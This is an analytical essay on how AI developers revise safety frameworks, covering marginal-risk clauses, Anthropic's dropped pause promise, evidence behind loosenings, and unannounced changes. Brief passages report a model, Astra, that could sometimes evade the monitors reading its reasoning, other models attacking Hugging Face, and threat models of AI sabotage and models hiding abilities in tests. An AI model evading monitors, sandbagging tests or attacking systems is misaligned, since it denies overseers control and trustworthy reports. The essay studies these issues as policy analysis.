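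If nuclear regulators put the burden on tightening, a higher bar for loosening AI commitments can hardly be a general principle of safety. But under the backfit rule, the commission doesn't have to weigh costs when a change is necessary for adequate protection of the public or to bring a plant into compliance with existing requirements. The burden therefore applies only to improvements beyond a level of safety that an independent regulator already considers adequate. No regulator has established such a level for frontier AI, so a developer cannot yet claim the same protection against new safeguards. Its claim would also be weaker, because adding a filter to a model rarely requires anything like shutting down a reactor to replace its pipes.

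## The case for judging a change by what rivals do

A stronger valve at one nuclear plant protects the plant's neighbors whatever happens at other plants. A misuse filter on an AI model protects people less reliably, because an attacker who gets a refusal from one company's model can try another's. If the second model is just as capable and has no filter, the first company's filter may prevent almost no harm. Some developers therefore want to judge their commitments partly by marginal risk, which is the danger their own models add to what already exists. Such a company needs evidence about its rivals before it loosens a safeguard, and it usually knows much less about them than about itself.

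### Whether a lone pause helps

Anthropic defines a marginal risk argument as one that makes the risks from its own systems look relatively lower in light of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The size of that reduction depends on whether the two sets of risks overlap.

Suppose a group will try to build a weapon with whatever model will help it, and one unfiltered model gives it a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. A second unfiltered model of the same ability might raise that chance to 2.2%, since the group already has most of what it needs. The second model's absolute risk is 2%, but its marginal risk is only 0.2 percentage points. Now suppose that two models each have an independent 2% chance of escaping their developer's control and causing a catastrophe. Together they carry a risk of 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%, so the second model adds 1.96 points, nearly its whole absolute risk.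 A rival's carelessness is therefore a much better excuse for a missing misuse filter than for skipping a check on whether a model has dangerous goals, but Anthropic's policy doesn't distinguish between the two.

Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others went ahead without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe.

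There is a little evidence on how much a developer loses by delaying alone. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but limited them to a small group of cyber-defense partners until their general release in June, while it built stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks the delay probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic remained one of the leading developers, but it had kept developing models during the delay. Even so, by October it said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. A year-long halt in training could be much worse for Anthropic's influence than a four-month delay in release.

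### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 contains a clause for the case where another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, but only if:

1. it has rigorously confirmed that this has happened;
2. it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
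3. it publicly acknowledges the change;
4. it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back up that claim.

The first condition is demanding, because a forecast or rumor about a rival would not meet it. It can also be harder to meet than OpenAI's announcement suggests. The announcement mentions only a rival's release of a risky system, which outsiders can test. The framework also covers a system that a rival has developed but not released, and OpenAI would have trouble confirming anything about that.

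The fourth condition requires only that OpenAI stay more protective than its laxest competitor. If a rival scored 20 out of 100 on some measure of protection, OpenAI could drop from 90 to 21 and still meet the condition. Only the second condition could prevent that drop, and OpenAI itself judges whether an increase in risk is meaningful. The fourth condition also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

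A less conspicuous passage, on ordinary releases, may matter more in practice. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a release's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", which it judges from rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI does not attach the four conditions to this step, so the group could accept a somewhat weaker safeguard because the danger already exists elsewhere, without announcing any adjustment. Public evidence is also a poor guide to rivals' safeguards, since companies have good reasons not to describe their filters in detail.

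Fortune reported criticism of the rival clause when OpenAI published it. Critics such as Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, fear a race to the bottom, in which each company treats the others' lapses as permission for its own. OpenAI wrote the fourth condition to prevent such a race. The condition keeps OpenAI from becoming the laxest developer, but every other developer could still lower its standards most of the way to the laxest one's level.

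Google DeepMind's framework has looser wording. In the February 2025 version, the company recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, saying they would do society little good unless other developers adopted them too. It also says its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It doesn't specify how many others, how it would find out, or who would decide, whereas OpenAI would at least have to announce that it was using its clause.

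### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's old promise about absolute risk implied that the company would pause if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in an analysis for the research institute GovAI, trace how the exception to this promise grew. In 2023 it covered an "extreme emergency" in which AI could help with the defense, such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From 2024 it covered any less careful rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic said that if it used the exception, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

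The 2026 policy describes the old promise as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which leaves out the exception. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the old text stated very clearly when Anthropic would pause. He is right about the conditions for pausing, but the exception made the promise conditional, as Williams and Freund say.

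In announcing the rewrite, Anthropic said it had hoped the first policy would force it to build safeguards and lead other developers to copy the policy. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help people agree about the danger, and that governments would help by the time the most expensive safeguards were necessary. Anthropic thinks the first two hopes were largely met. It built filters against biological misuse at reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

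The other hopes failed. Tests of biological risk were inconclusive, so the company had a weak case to make to others. The US government turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report on securing model weights by RAND, a research institute. RAND describes its highest security level, designed to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers, as "currently not possible".

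That report supports giving up on RAND's highest level of security, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic also turned the level below, which aims to keep out most state-backed thieves, into a recommendation. A promise to pause without a safeguard matters most when the safeguard can't be built, so showing that it can't be built doesn't justify dropping the promise. Anthropic also needed the argument that pausing alone would do harm. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was then the Responsible Scaling Officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* called the change striking and noted that headlines about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had drawn attention away from it.

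The new policy has separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends to the whole industry. The columns nearly match on help with known biological weapons and differ most on models that could automate the work of top research teams. For those models, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that no user, thief or insider, including a company's own chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run research projects, improve monitoring and publish the results. It says it cannot "unilaterally make guarantees" about AI that advanced.

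In exchange, Anthropic committed to new disclosures. The first Roadmap included plans for unconventional security research, central records of Anthropic's AI development that AI systems would search for threats, and a "regulatory ladder" of proposed laws that grow stricter as risk increases. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must assess how much absolute risk remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. It also promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its own marginal contribution is small.

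An outside organization that reviews Anthropic's report may not have a financial interest in the company, and its reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The reviewers receive the report with almost no redactions, have 30 days to comment, and may publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. None of Anthropic's models required this review when the company introduced it.

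Williams and Freund value these additions but doubt that they replace the pause. A pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and it might have pushed others to act. A report stating that the risk is unacceptable but a release is justified will attract less attention.

### What Anthropic must know about its rivals

Anthropic's commitments that depend on competitors are in an appendix to the policy. They cover three situations:

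| Situation | What Anthropic needs to know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| It is in the lead with a highly capable model | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes its lead is significant |
| Its competitors have strong protections | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
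| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is significantly better and that Anthropic could match it at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

In each case, Anthropic is bound only if it has good evidence about other companies, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If nobody can find out what a rival is doing, Anthropic's promises in the appendix never take effect, whereas OpenAI's clause requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards.

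One careless rival near the frontier is enough to cancel the second promise. The first may also require little. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month, which would limit how long it had to wait. These clauses concerned hypothetical models until November 2026, when Anthropic declared its automated-research threshold met. That threshold is also its test for a "highly capable" model.

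A separate rule applies when Anthropic cites rivals' conduct to justify going ahead. If it finds that AI systems like its own are imposing a high absolute risk across the industry, and relies partly on marginal risk to proceed, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors. The report must explain how the comparison affected the decision and what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the Board and the Trust must also approve the report.

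This is the strongest check in the three companies' clauses, because someone outside management can say no. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether a role is major or how good the information about competitors has to be, so the directors and trustees could be voting on the company's best guess about a rival's security.

### A change based on a forecast

Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen", but it thought this likely enough to prepare for. The most important loosening of a safety commitment so far was therefore based on a prediction about other companies.

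Anthropic gave reasonable evidence for parts of the prediction, such as the slow pace of federal action, but very little about its rivals. In its announcement, it named no developer that was about to pass a dangerous threshold without protections. It reported that several other companies had adopted similar frameworks and that some had built biological filters like its own, which is weak evidence against the prediction. Under OpenAI's first condition, a company could not lower a safeguard based on evidence like this.

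The old exception already covered the feared situation, so the rewrite matters mainly when that situation hasn't arrived or when nobody can tell whether it has.

The best defense of acting early is that Anthropic wanted to change the policy "before we reach these higher levels". A company that waits until a rival is overtaking it will rewrite its rules with a model ready to ship, which is when Mowshowitz trusts such changes least. The timing wasn't perfect, since by Amodei's account the first Mythos-class models appeared that same month. But Anthropic then held those models back for four months, so it is hard to argue that the company dropped its promise in order to rush them out.

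But Anthropic could have acted early without dropping the promise, by specifying in advance what evidence about a rival would free the company from it. Williams and Freund consider a similar option, keeping the promise and using the exception when necessary. They object that the company would be tempted to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. That is true, but the new policy creates the same temptation, because it also lets Anthropic justify a release by arguing that the marginal risk is small. Its advantage over the old exception is that the company has to write the argument down and, in major cases, get it past the Board and the Trust.

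### Trust and the race to the top

Mowshowitz's main complaint about the rewrite is that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which he thinks makes coordination between AI companies harder. He writes that Anthropic now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic instead of firm barriers to release. He adds that it already seemed to be mostly working that way when it released Claude Opus 4.6, so the new text may describe its practice more honestly.

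His point about coordination is directly relevant to marginal risk, because a company's offer to hold back if others do only works if the others believe it. Anthropic made such offers harder to believe by withdrawing a promise that many people had thought binding. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic did little to correct that impression. They also worry that other companies will cite the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting anything like Risk Reports.

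The dispute resumed in October 2026, during the argument over Anthropic's draft federal bill. Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, posted nine criticisms of the company. The fifth was that the 2026 policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk. Others concerned its $500 billion in computing deals, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

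Amodei replied at length two days later. According to Mowshowitz, he dismissed the first four items as ordinary business, accepted that the company could have handled the last three better, and defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility. He also listed decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer, including the Mythos delay, strict biological filters, support for California's SB 53, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He called the strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible development is possible and so raises the standard for everyone. He argued that this works much better if the company is at the frontier.

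Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make real sacrifices without a binding promise. It did so again in November, when it paused general releases. This record answers critics who think the company dropped its commitment because it never intended to hold back, but it doesn't address Calvin's point, since a rival or a regulator can't plan around sacrifices that Anthropic may or may not make.

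The race to the top is also hard to reconcile with marginal risk arguments, which treat the danger from other developers as "unavoidable". Amodei believes that Anthropic's conduct changes what other developers do, and the quick spread of safety frameworks after 2023 supports this. If Anthropic can raise its rivals' standards by tightening, it can probably lower them by loosening. Suppose that dropping a safeguard adds 0.2 points of risk directly and has a 20% chance of leading a rival to drop one worth 3 points. The expected increase is then 0.2 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.8 points, four times the estimate Anthropic would get by assuming its rival's behavior was fixed.

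### Two companies and one mistake

Clauses like these can lead companies to loosen together even when every one of them would rather keep its safeguards. Take two companies, A and B, whose models are equally capable. Both have filters against biological misuse, and the chance of a catastrophic attack depends on how many filters are in place:

| Companies with a filter | Chance of a catastrophic attack |
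|---|---|
| Both | 1% |
| One | 4% |
| Neither | 5% |

Most of the added risk comes from the first company to go without a filter, because an attacker needs only one unfiltered model. Each company has promised to keep its filter unless removing it would add less than 2 points to the overall risk. A must therefore keep its filter if B has one, because removing it would add 3 points, but A may remove it if B has none, because that would add only 1 point.

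B doesn't describe its filter publicly because it doesn't want attackers to study it. A's staff get dangerous answers from B's model, not realizing that their account is one B has exempted from the filter for vetted researchers. A concludes that B has dropped its filter, and removes its own. A thinks this raises the risk from 4% to 5%, but it actually raises it from 1% to 4%.

B then tests A's model and correctly finds no filter. B follows the same rule and removes its own filter, which raises the risk to 5%. When A checks again, it finds that B has no filter, so A's original mistake now appears correct. Neither company has much reason to restore its filter alone, because that would reduce the risk by only 1 point, even though restoring both filters would reduce it by 4.

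A could have started this without being reckless. Let *q* be the probability that B has no filter. Removing A's filter then adds an expected *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 3, or 3 − 2*q* points, which is below 2 whenever *q* is above 0.5. A company that goes by expected risk may therefore remove its filter once it thinks its rival probably has none. Because one such mistake is enough, the companies are more likely to lose their filters when there are more of them. If each has a 10% chance of making the mistake in a given year, and the others respond as B did, two companies have a 19% chance of losing their filters within a year, and ten have a 65% chance.

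OpenAI's conditions would help here. A would have to confirm rigorously that B had no filter, which would take more than testing one account. A would also have to acknowledge the change publicly, which would give B a chance to object. That acknowledgment would be more useful if A had to make it a month before the change, but OpenAI's clause sets no notice period. Because A would have to remain more protective than B, it couldn't remove its filter entirely, though both companies could still end up with much weaker ones.

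Anthropic's unconditional promise to maintain its protections against known biological weapons would prevent this failure. For more advanced models, however, Anthropic promises in its appendix to match its competitors once there is strong evidence that they can already show the risk is contained. If every company adopted that wording, each could wait for the others to go first. Anthropic says it intends to invest in demonstrating its own safety, which could end the wait, but it isn't obliged to reach the standard before its rivals do.

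A could have avoided its mistake if someone it trusted had been able to inspect B. An outside evaluator with access to both companies could confirm that a filter was running for ordinary customers and withstood serious attacks, without telling A how it worked. The evaluator would have to repeat the check regularly, because B could switch the filter off the day after an inspection. If such checks cut the yearly chance of a mistake from 10% to 1%, two companies would have about a 2% chance of losing their filters, and ten would have about a 10% chance.

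Some of this access now exists. Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had permanently opened its safety practices to outsiders, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Amodei has urged other developers to do the same, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for competitors to agree to "third-party evaluators"* (2026). Until they do, the evaluators can help OpenAI avoid misjudging Anthropic, but they can't give Anthropic the same help with OpenAI.

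Accurate information is not enough if B really has removed its filter, because A's rule then allows A to remove its own. The companies would need to agree to restore both filters on the same day, once an evaluator has confirmed that both are ready. A regulator could order this without an agreement. Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed every frontier developer. Williams and Freund accept that the political climate makes this difficult, but think that Anthropic, by its own logic, should be pushing harder for it.

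## Whether announced revisions followed new evidence

Most revisions of safety commitments have little to do with rivals, and the evidence for them is inside the company making the change. Karnofsky thinks experience has shown that many early commitments were badly designed. Mowshowitz expects companies to loosen commitments that get in the way of a release. How suspicious people should be of the next loosening depends partly on which view better describes past ones.

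A company may revise a safety commitment because it has learned something or because it wants to escape a burden. These explanations overlap, since a company can learn that a rule is bad by finding it burdensome, but they lead to different predictions. A company that has learned something should be able to name a fact it didn't have when it wrote the rule, and the change should go about as far as that fact supports. A company that wants to escape a burden will tend to act shortly before the rule would have constrained it, and it could often have given the same reason years earlier.

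The table shows eight changes from 2024 and 2025 that relaxed or removed something, and for which Anthropic and OpenAI published reasons.

| Revision | Old rule | New rule | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and survive on its own needs stronger safeguards | Such a model gets more testing, and Anthropic speeds up its preparations | At the level first chosen, the ability doesn't call for stronger safeguards |
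| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full tests every three months | Full tests every six months | Frequent rounds crowded out better ones |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Tests must leave a sixfold buffer before a threshold | Informal forecasts of future abilities | Nobody can yet say how large the buffer should be |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Define the next level's tests before developing models at the current level | Reconsider every threshold whenever safeguards move up a level | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels |
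| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security need not stop highly sophisticated insiders working for states | Security need not stop any sophisticated insider, or any insider working for a state | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks in question |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The framework tracks persuasion | Other company policies cover it | It doesn't meet the criteria for tracking |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The framework tracks nuclear and radiological weapons | OpenAI studies them without setting thresholds | Nobody can study them fully outside a classified setting |
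| OpenAI, April 2025 | Four risk levels, with no release above "medium" | Two levels, with release at "High" if safeguards suffice | The lower levels played no part in the work |

### A late round of tests

Anthropic made its October 2024 changes after reviewing its first year under the policy and finding four lapses. Three were the late round of tests, the replaced test tasks and the skipped prompting techniques. The fourth was that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It began tracking gaps like the skipped techniques, and in the other three cases it changed the rule. Karnofsky and Mowshowitz could each have predicted that pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't favor either view.

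A round that ran three days late is weak evidence for doubling a three-month interval, since the delay was only about 3% of it. Anthropic's broader reason, that teams testing so often couldn't make the tests more thorough, is better. Anthropic also thought the extra three days had improved the results. A company can learn these things only by running the tests, so they count as new evidence. But Anthropic published no figures on how long a round took or what the extra days uncovered.

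A longer interval also lets a model improve more between rounds of testing. If improvements after the main training raise its score on dangerous tasks by two points a month, the score can rise by 12 points in six months, compared with six points in three months. Anthropic limits this by also requiring new tests whenever effective compute, a measure of training that counts better algorithms as extra computing power, grows fourfold.

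Anthropic had promised a buffer to ensure that tests gave a warning while a model was still well short of a threshold, with the distance measured by how much further a developer would have to scale the model up. It reported that it couldn't keep this promise because its techniques couldn't predict that distance with confidence, and few specialists would dispute this. But not knowing how close a model is to danger is an odd reason to ask for a less exact margin, and Anthropic could have applied safeguards earlier instead. It argued that the risk was minimal for now because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and conceded that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

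Anthropic said it had originally wanted some trigger for self-copying in place while it learned more about the possible threats. A placeholder like this probably deserves less deference than a considered judgment. But Anthropic didn't explain what it had since learned about the threats, so readers learn little about why it changed its mind.

Anthropic's reason for a smaller change fits that change much more closely. The company had promised to protect even its less capable models against distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its outputs. It dropped the promise for those models because none of them had reached a potentially harmful capability threshold. If the original can't do much harm, a copy probably can't either. The reason also limits the change, because it no longer applies once a model crosses a threshold.

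No release is known to have depended on the October changes. Anthropic's models were still under its basic level of protection, and the old policy mainly required staff time every three months. On the whole, Anthropic seems to have based these revisions on what it learned, though readers have to take its word for most of the lessons.

### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

By the spring of 2025, commitments that had been theoretical were about to apply. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and the third, ASL-3, is meant to make a model hard to misuse for catastrophic harm and its weights hard to steal. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 3.7, it decided that the model didn't need ASL-3 but acknowledged the "very real possibility" that its next models would. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it put the protections in place in anticipation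 of those models.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic promised in 2023 to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The promise was meant to prevent a company from building a dangerous model before it had worked out how to recognize a more dangerous one. Anthropic dropped it in a revision on March 31, 2025. The web summary of that revision mentions the replacement but doesn't say that the promise was removed.

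Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next capability level before reaching the current one, on the grounds that capability thresholds don't come in discrete levels. It was right about thresholds. A model might be able to help a novice make a biological weapon while remaining a poor AI researcher, and then "the next level" has no single meaning. But that justified only rewording the promise. Anthropic could easily have promised to define tests for the next threshold in each domain before reaching the current one.

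Obsolete objected in May that Anthropic was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having publicly defined ASL-4. The complaint is fair about the promise but overstates how little Anthropic had written down. The March revision added a threshold for helping state weapons programs and separated out one for dramatically faster AI research, and both called for safeguards beyond ASL-3. But in October 2024, Anthropic had mostly stopped specifying tests in advance, replacing them with an affirmative case for each model.

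The insider exemption came even closer to when the rule would apply. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 and first put ASL-3 into effect on May 22.

Anthropic argued for this loosening in more detail than for any other before 2026. It reasoned that biological misuse becomes likely when large numbers of people can use an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's restrictions on nearly any question) is more likely to allow this than theft. Few employees could steal a model, so excluding them from the standard hardly changes the total risk. Anthropic also argued that the danger from models that automate AI research generally comes from AI systems committing sabotage inside the company, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

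The argument about biology depends on numbers that Anthropic didn't publish. Suppose the chance of a universal jailbreak in a given year is 30%, and the company fixes it within 14 days. The expected exposure is 0.3 × 14, or about four days. Suppose the chance that an insider steals the model and posts it online is 0.5%, but the stolen copy stays dangerous for three years. The expected exposure is 0.005 × 1,095, or about five and a half days. On these invented figures, theft is 60 times less likely than a jailbreak but causes slightly more expected exposure. If the theft risk were 0.05%, the expected exposure would be about half a day, and Anthropic would be right to ignore it.

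The argument about research is weaker, because a state that obtained a model able to automate research could use it to speed up its own program, whether or not the model sabotaged anyone.

Neither argument rests on anything discovered that spring. Anthropic had addressed the same subject in October 2024, when it clarified which attackers the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. It already knew roughly how many employees could steal a model and that a jailbreak would reach more people than a theft. By May, Anthropic was also close to having to meet the standard.

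Still, Anthropic adopted ASL-3 for Opus 4 before it was sure the model needed it. If it had waited for proof of danger, it could have released the model without these protections and left the old wording about insiders in place for later. It may have narrowed the standard because it was adopting it early, in which case the public got most of a safeguard sooner instead of all of it later. Outsiders could test this if they knew when Anthropic first met the standard as originally worded. If it already did in April, the amendment wasn't needed for compliance, but if it never did, the amendment kept the company in compliance with its own policy.

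### Reasons written into the same document

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's revision of April 15, 2025 followed new evidence, because the company changed the structure and contents of its framework at the same time. OpenAI released a new model, o3, the next day, but said that none of its models was yet capable enough, even without safeguards, to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking.

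OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories, saying it didn't fit the criteria for them, which OpenAI had introduced in the same version. It didn't report finding that its models were less persuasive than it had feared. It argued instead that many of the problems need societal solutions, and that it already bans using its products to manipulate political views.

The old framework, quoted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, defined "Critical" persuasion as a model's ability to convince almost anyone to act on a belief, even against their own interests. Such a model could presumably start a bank run, which might well cause the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI counts as severe. The review calls OpenAI's reasoning "entirely unpersuasive". The reviewer also asked o3, which called the argument logically coherent but strategically unconvincing and recommended restoring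 persuasion at least as a research category. An AI model's opinion of its maker's policy is weak evidence, but the suggestion was sensible because OpenAI had made nuclear weapons a research category.

For nuclear and radiological weapons, OpenAI explained that the necessary expertise is classified, that materials such as plutonium are hard to get, and that nobody can study the subject properly without a clearance. All of this was already true when OpenAI (2023) published its first framework. The company may have appreciated it only after trying to build tests, which would be a respectable reason, but it doesn't say so. A risk that is hard to study also isn't necessarily small. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it plans to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government if a model shows such an ability.

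The removal of the low and medium levels attracted the most attention but may have been the least important of these changes. Fortune contrasted the old ceiling of medium risk with OpenAI's new willingness to release "high risk" models if it took appropriate steps. The loosening may be smaller than this contrast suggests, because the old and new levels measure different things. Under the old framework, OpenAI reran its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, so a model that could help make a weapon might drop to "medium" because it refused the testers' questions. The new levels describe what the model can do before any safeguards.

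OpenAI calls the old method flawed without elaborating. One flaw is that a model that refuses every question on a test gets a low score, even if an attacker can get past the refusals in an afternoon. The new rule requires OpenAI to examine each safeguard separately and estimate how well it works. This is a better method and could be stricter, but the result is harder to check. Readers could compare the published score with the old ceiling of "medium", whereas now a committee judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk, subject to approval by OpenAI's executives.

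In its general explanation, OpenAI also said it was releasing models more often than before, so it needed automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check them. It also shifted priority from safety drills to continuously attacking its own safeguards. OpenAI chooses how often it releases models, so it was openly citing the burden of testing as a reason for the revision.

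Much of the new document was stricter. OpenAI introduced reports on the strength of its safeguards and began to study whether models hide their abilities in tests or undermine the measures meant to contain them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the structure more sensible than before and welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company, which the old framework had covered in one "extremely frustrating sentence". It also called the proposed safeguards against such models inadequate and raised concerns about the thresholds, especially for hacking. OpenAI didn't offer much evidence for the stricter parts either, and no model had yet been caught escaping its testing environment and attacking another company.

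### Tightening after an alarm

In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its practices with more evidence than either company had offered for any of the loosenings in the table. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based its August 7 warning about Astra on tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. The company had reached its conclusion only the night before. The attack on Hugging Face by other OpenAI models was already public.

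OpenAI used these events to justify specific changes. Before the incident, it monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous. Afterwards, it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run until August 28. Each measure addresses a weakness that the incident or the tests had exposed. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that the changes were part of a broader tightening as models grow more capable, and not simply a reaction to the breach.

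Even this tightening came late by OpenAI's own schedule. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any model reached the Critical level, but it announced the rewrite eleven days after saying that Astra might already have reached it. It also paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new controls, although it had promised in 2025 to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The partial pause is consistent with that promise if the controls OpenAI listed on August 7 counted as specifying those safeguards, or if the duty to halt begins only once OpenAI has confirmed the level, which it did on September 1. A reader of the framework in 2025 would probably have expected a longer stop.

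OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported a result that counted against the release: Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and could sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI published no comparably unfavorable results about the options it gave up in 2025. By the end of September, OpenAI had gone further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said it was working on a framework for this.

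The contrast between August 2026 and the earlier loosenings is partly due to the kind of evidence available. An incident or a test score can reveal danger, while a needless rule only leaves staff thinking they could be doing something more useful. Companies that loosen a rule will therefore usually have less striking evidence, even when they are right, but they could still publish what they have. Anthropic, for example, could have reported how many weeks each quarterly round took and which improvements it had postponed as a result.

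### Which changes get a reason

Anthropic's change log allows a rough count of how many revisions followed new evidence. The classification below is one reading of the log. It excludes the February 2026 rewrite, for which the log refers readers elsewhere, and the rewording of thresholds during 2026.

| | Loosenings | Tightenings |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 9 | 7 |
| Anthropic gives a reason | 8 | 3 |
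| The reason cites experience with the old rule | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic cites a study or measurement | 0 | 0 |

The loosenings are the five Anthropic changes in the first table, the dropped protection against distillation, lighter checks for trusted users, the narrower circulation of unredacted Risk Reports, and the rule that lets a report describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier. Anthropic gave a real reason for all of these except the lighter checks for trusted users. It explained three tightenings, all from 2024: the new threshold for AI research, the affirmative case, and regular reports on capabilities and safeguards. It gave no reason for the new governance measures of 2024, the 2025 threshold on state weapons programs, or its 2026 promise to disclose redactions, which it said it was already keeping.

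The seventh tightening, on April 29, 2026, expanded the Long-Term Benefit Trust's powers. Anthropic let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and formally required regular briefings of the Trust. It described these changes in one sentence, without explaining them.

Someone else might count the 2025 promise to reconsider thresholds as a separate tightening, in which case Anthropic explained four out of eight. The gap would remain, which isn't surprising, because few people ask a company why it has become more careful. They should ask, because the public would learn quite different things about Anthropic's models depending on the reason. The Trust, for example, might have gained its powers because its members had found a problem in the first Risk Report, because critics had complained about the February rewrite, or because somebody had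 noticed a drafting oversight. Even for the AI research threshold, which was important and well explained, Anthropic offered an argument about what such models might do but no evidence that one was near.

Among the changes Anthropic lists, loosenings come with more justification than tightenings but hardly any more evidence. The longer explanations could mean that the company thought hard about a change or that it expected criticism, and the timing is a somewhat better guide to which. The October 2024 changes came when little depended on them, and several followed real experience. The March and May 2025 changes came just before the old rules would have applied, and Anthropic could have given the same reasons earlier. The closest match to Mowshowitz's worry is still xAI's late exemption of coding models from its honesty rule.

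Outside ratings don't establish whether a revision followed new evidence, because graders mostly judge what a framework promises. Experts grading for the Future of Life Institute's index could lower companies' scores for weakening their pledges to pause without knowing whether the companies had new evidence.

A count based on a change log is also biased, because it includes only the changes a company chose to list. Zhu found that companies across the industry don't clearly identify most of the commitments they weaken in their own accounts of the changes. So although Anthropic usually explains the loosenings it lists, it could still have made many others without explanation.

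## Changes made without announcement

Publicity can restrain a company from loosening a safety commitment only if someone outside the company notices the change. When a company leaves a change out of its change log, outsiders depend on watchdog groups, former employees, reporters and sometimes the company's later admissions to learn of it.

### Promises that disappeared from the page

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models as well as the base models. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrow set of examples, and testing fine-tuned versions can show how dangerous a model might become if someone specialized it for a harmful task. OpenAI dropped this general requirement in April 2025. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the change and wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", as Fortune reported. He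 also said he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

The change log for that revision has twelve entries, and none mentions the dropped requirement. The entry on testing methods describes only added detail on how OpenAI draws out a model's abilities. OpenAI kept part of the old rule and still mentions fine-tuning a model before testing if it plans to release the weights, because anyone could then retrain the model. This follows the reasonable principle that testers should have the same access as the attacker they are imagining. But the old rule also covered a thief who could steal the weights and fine-tune them.

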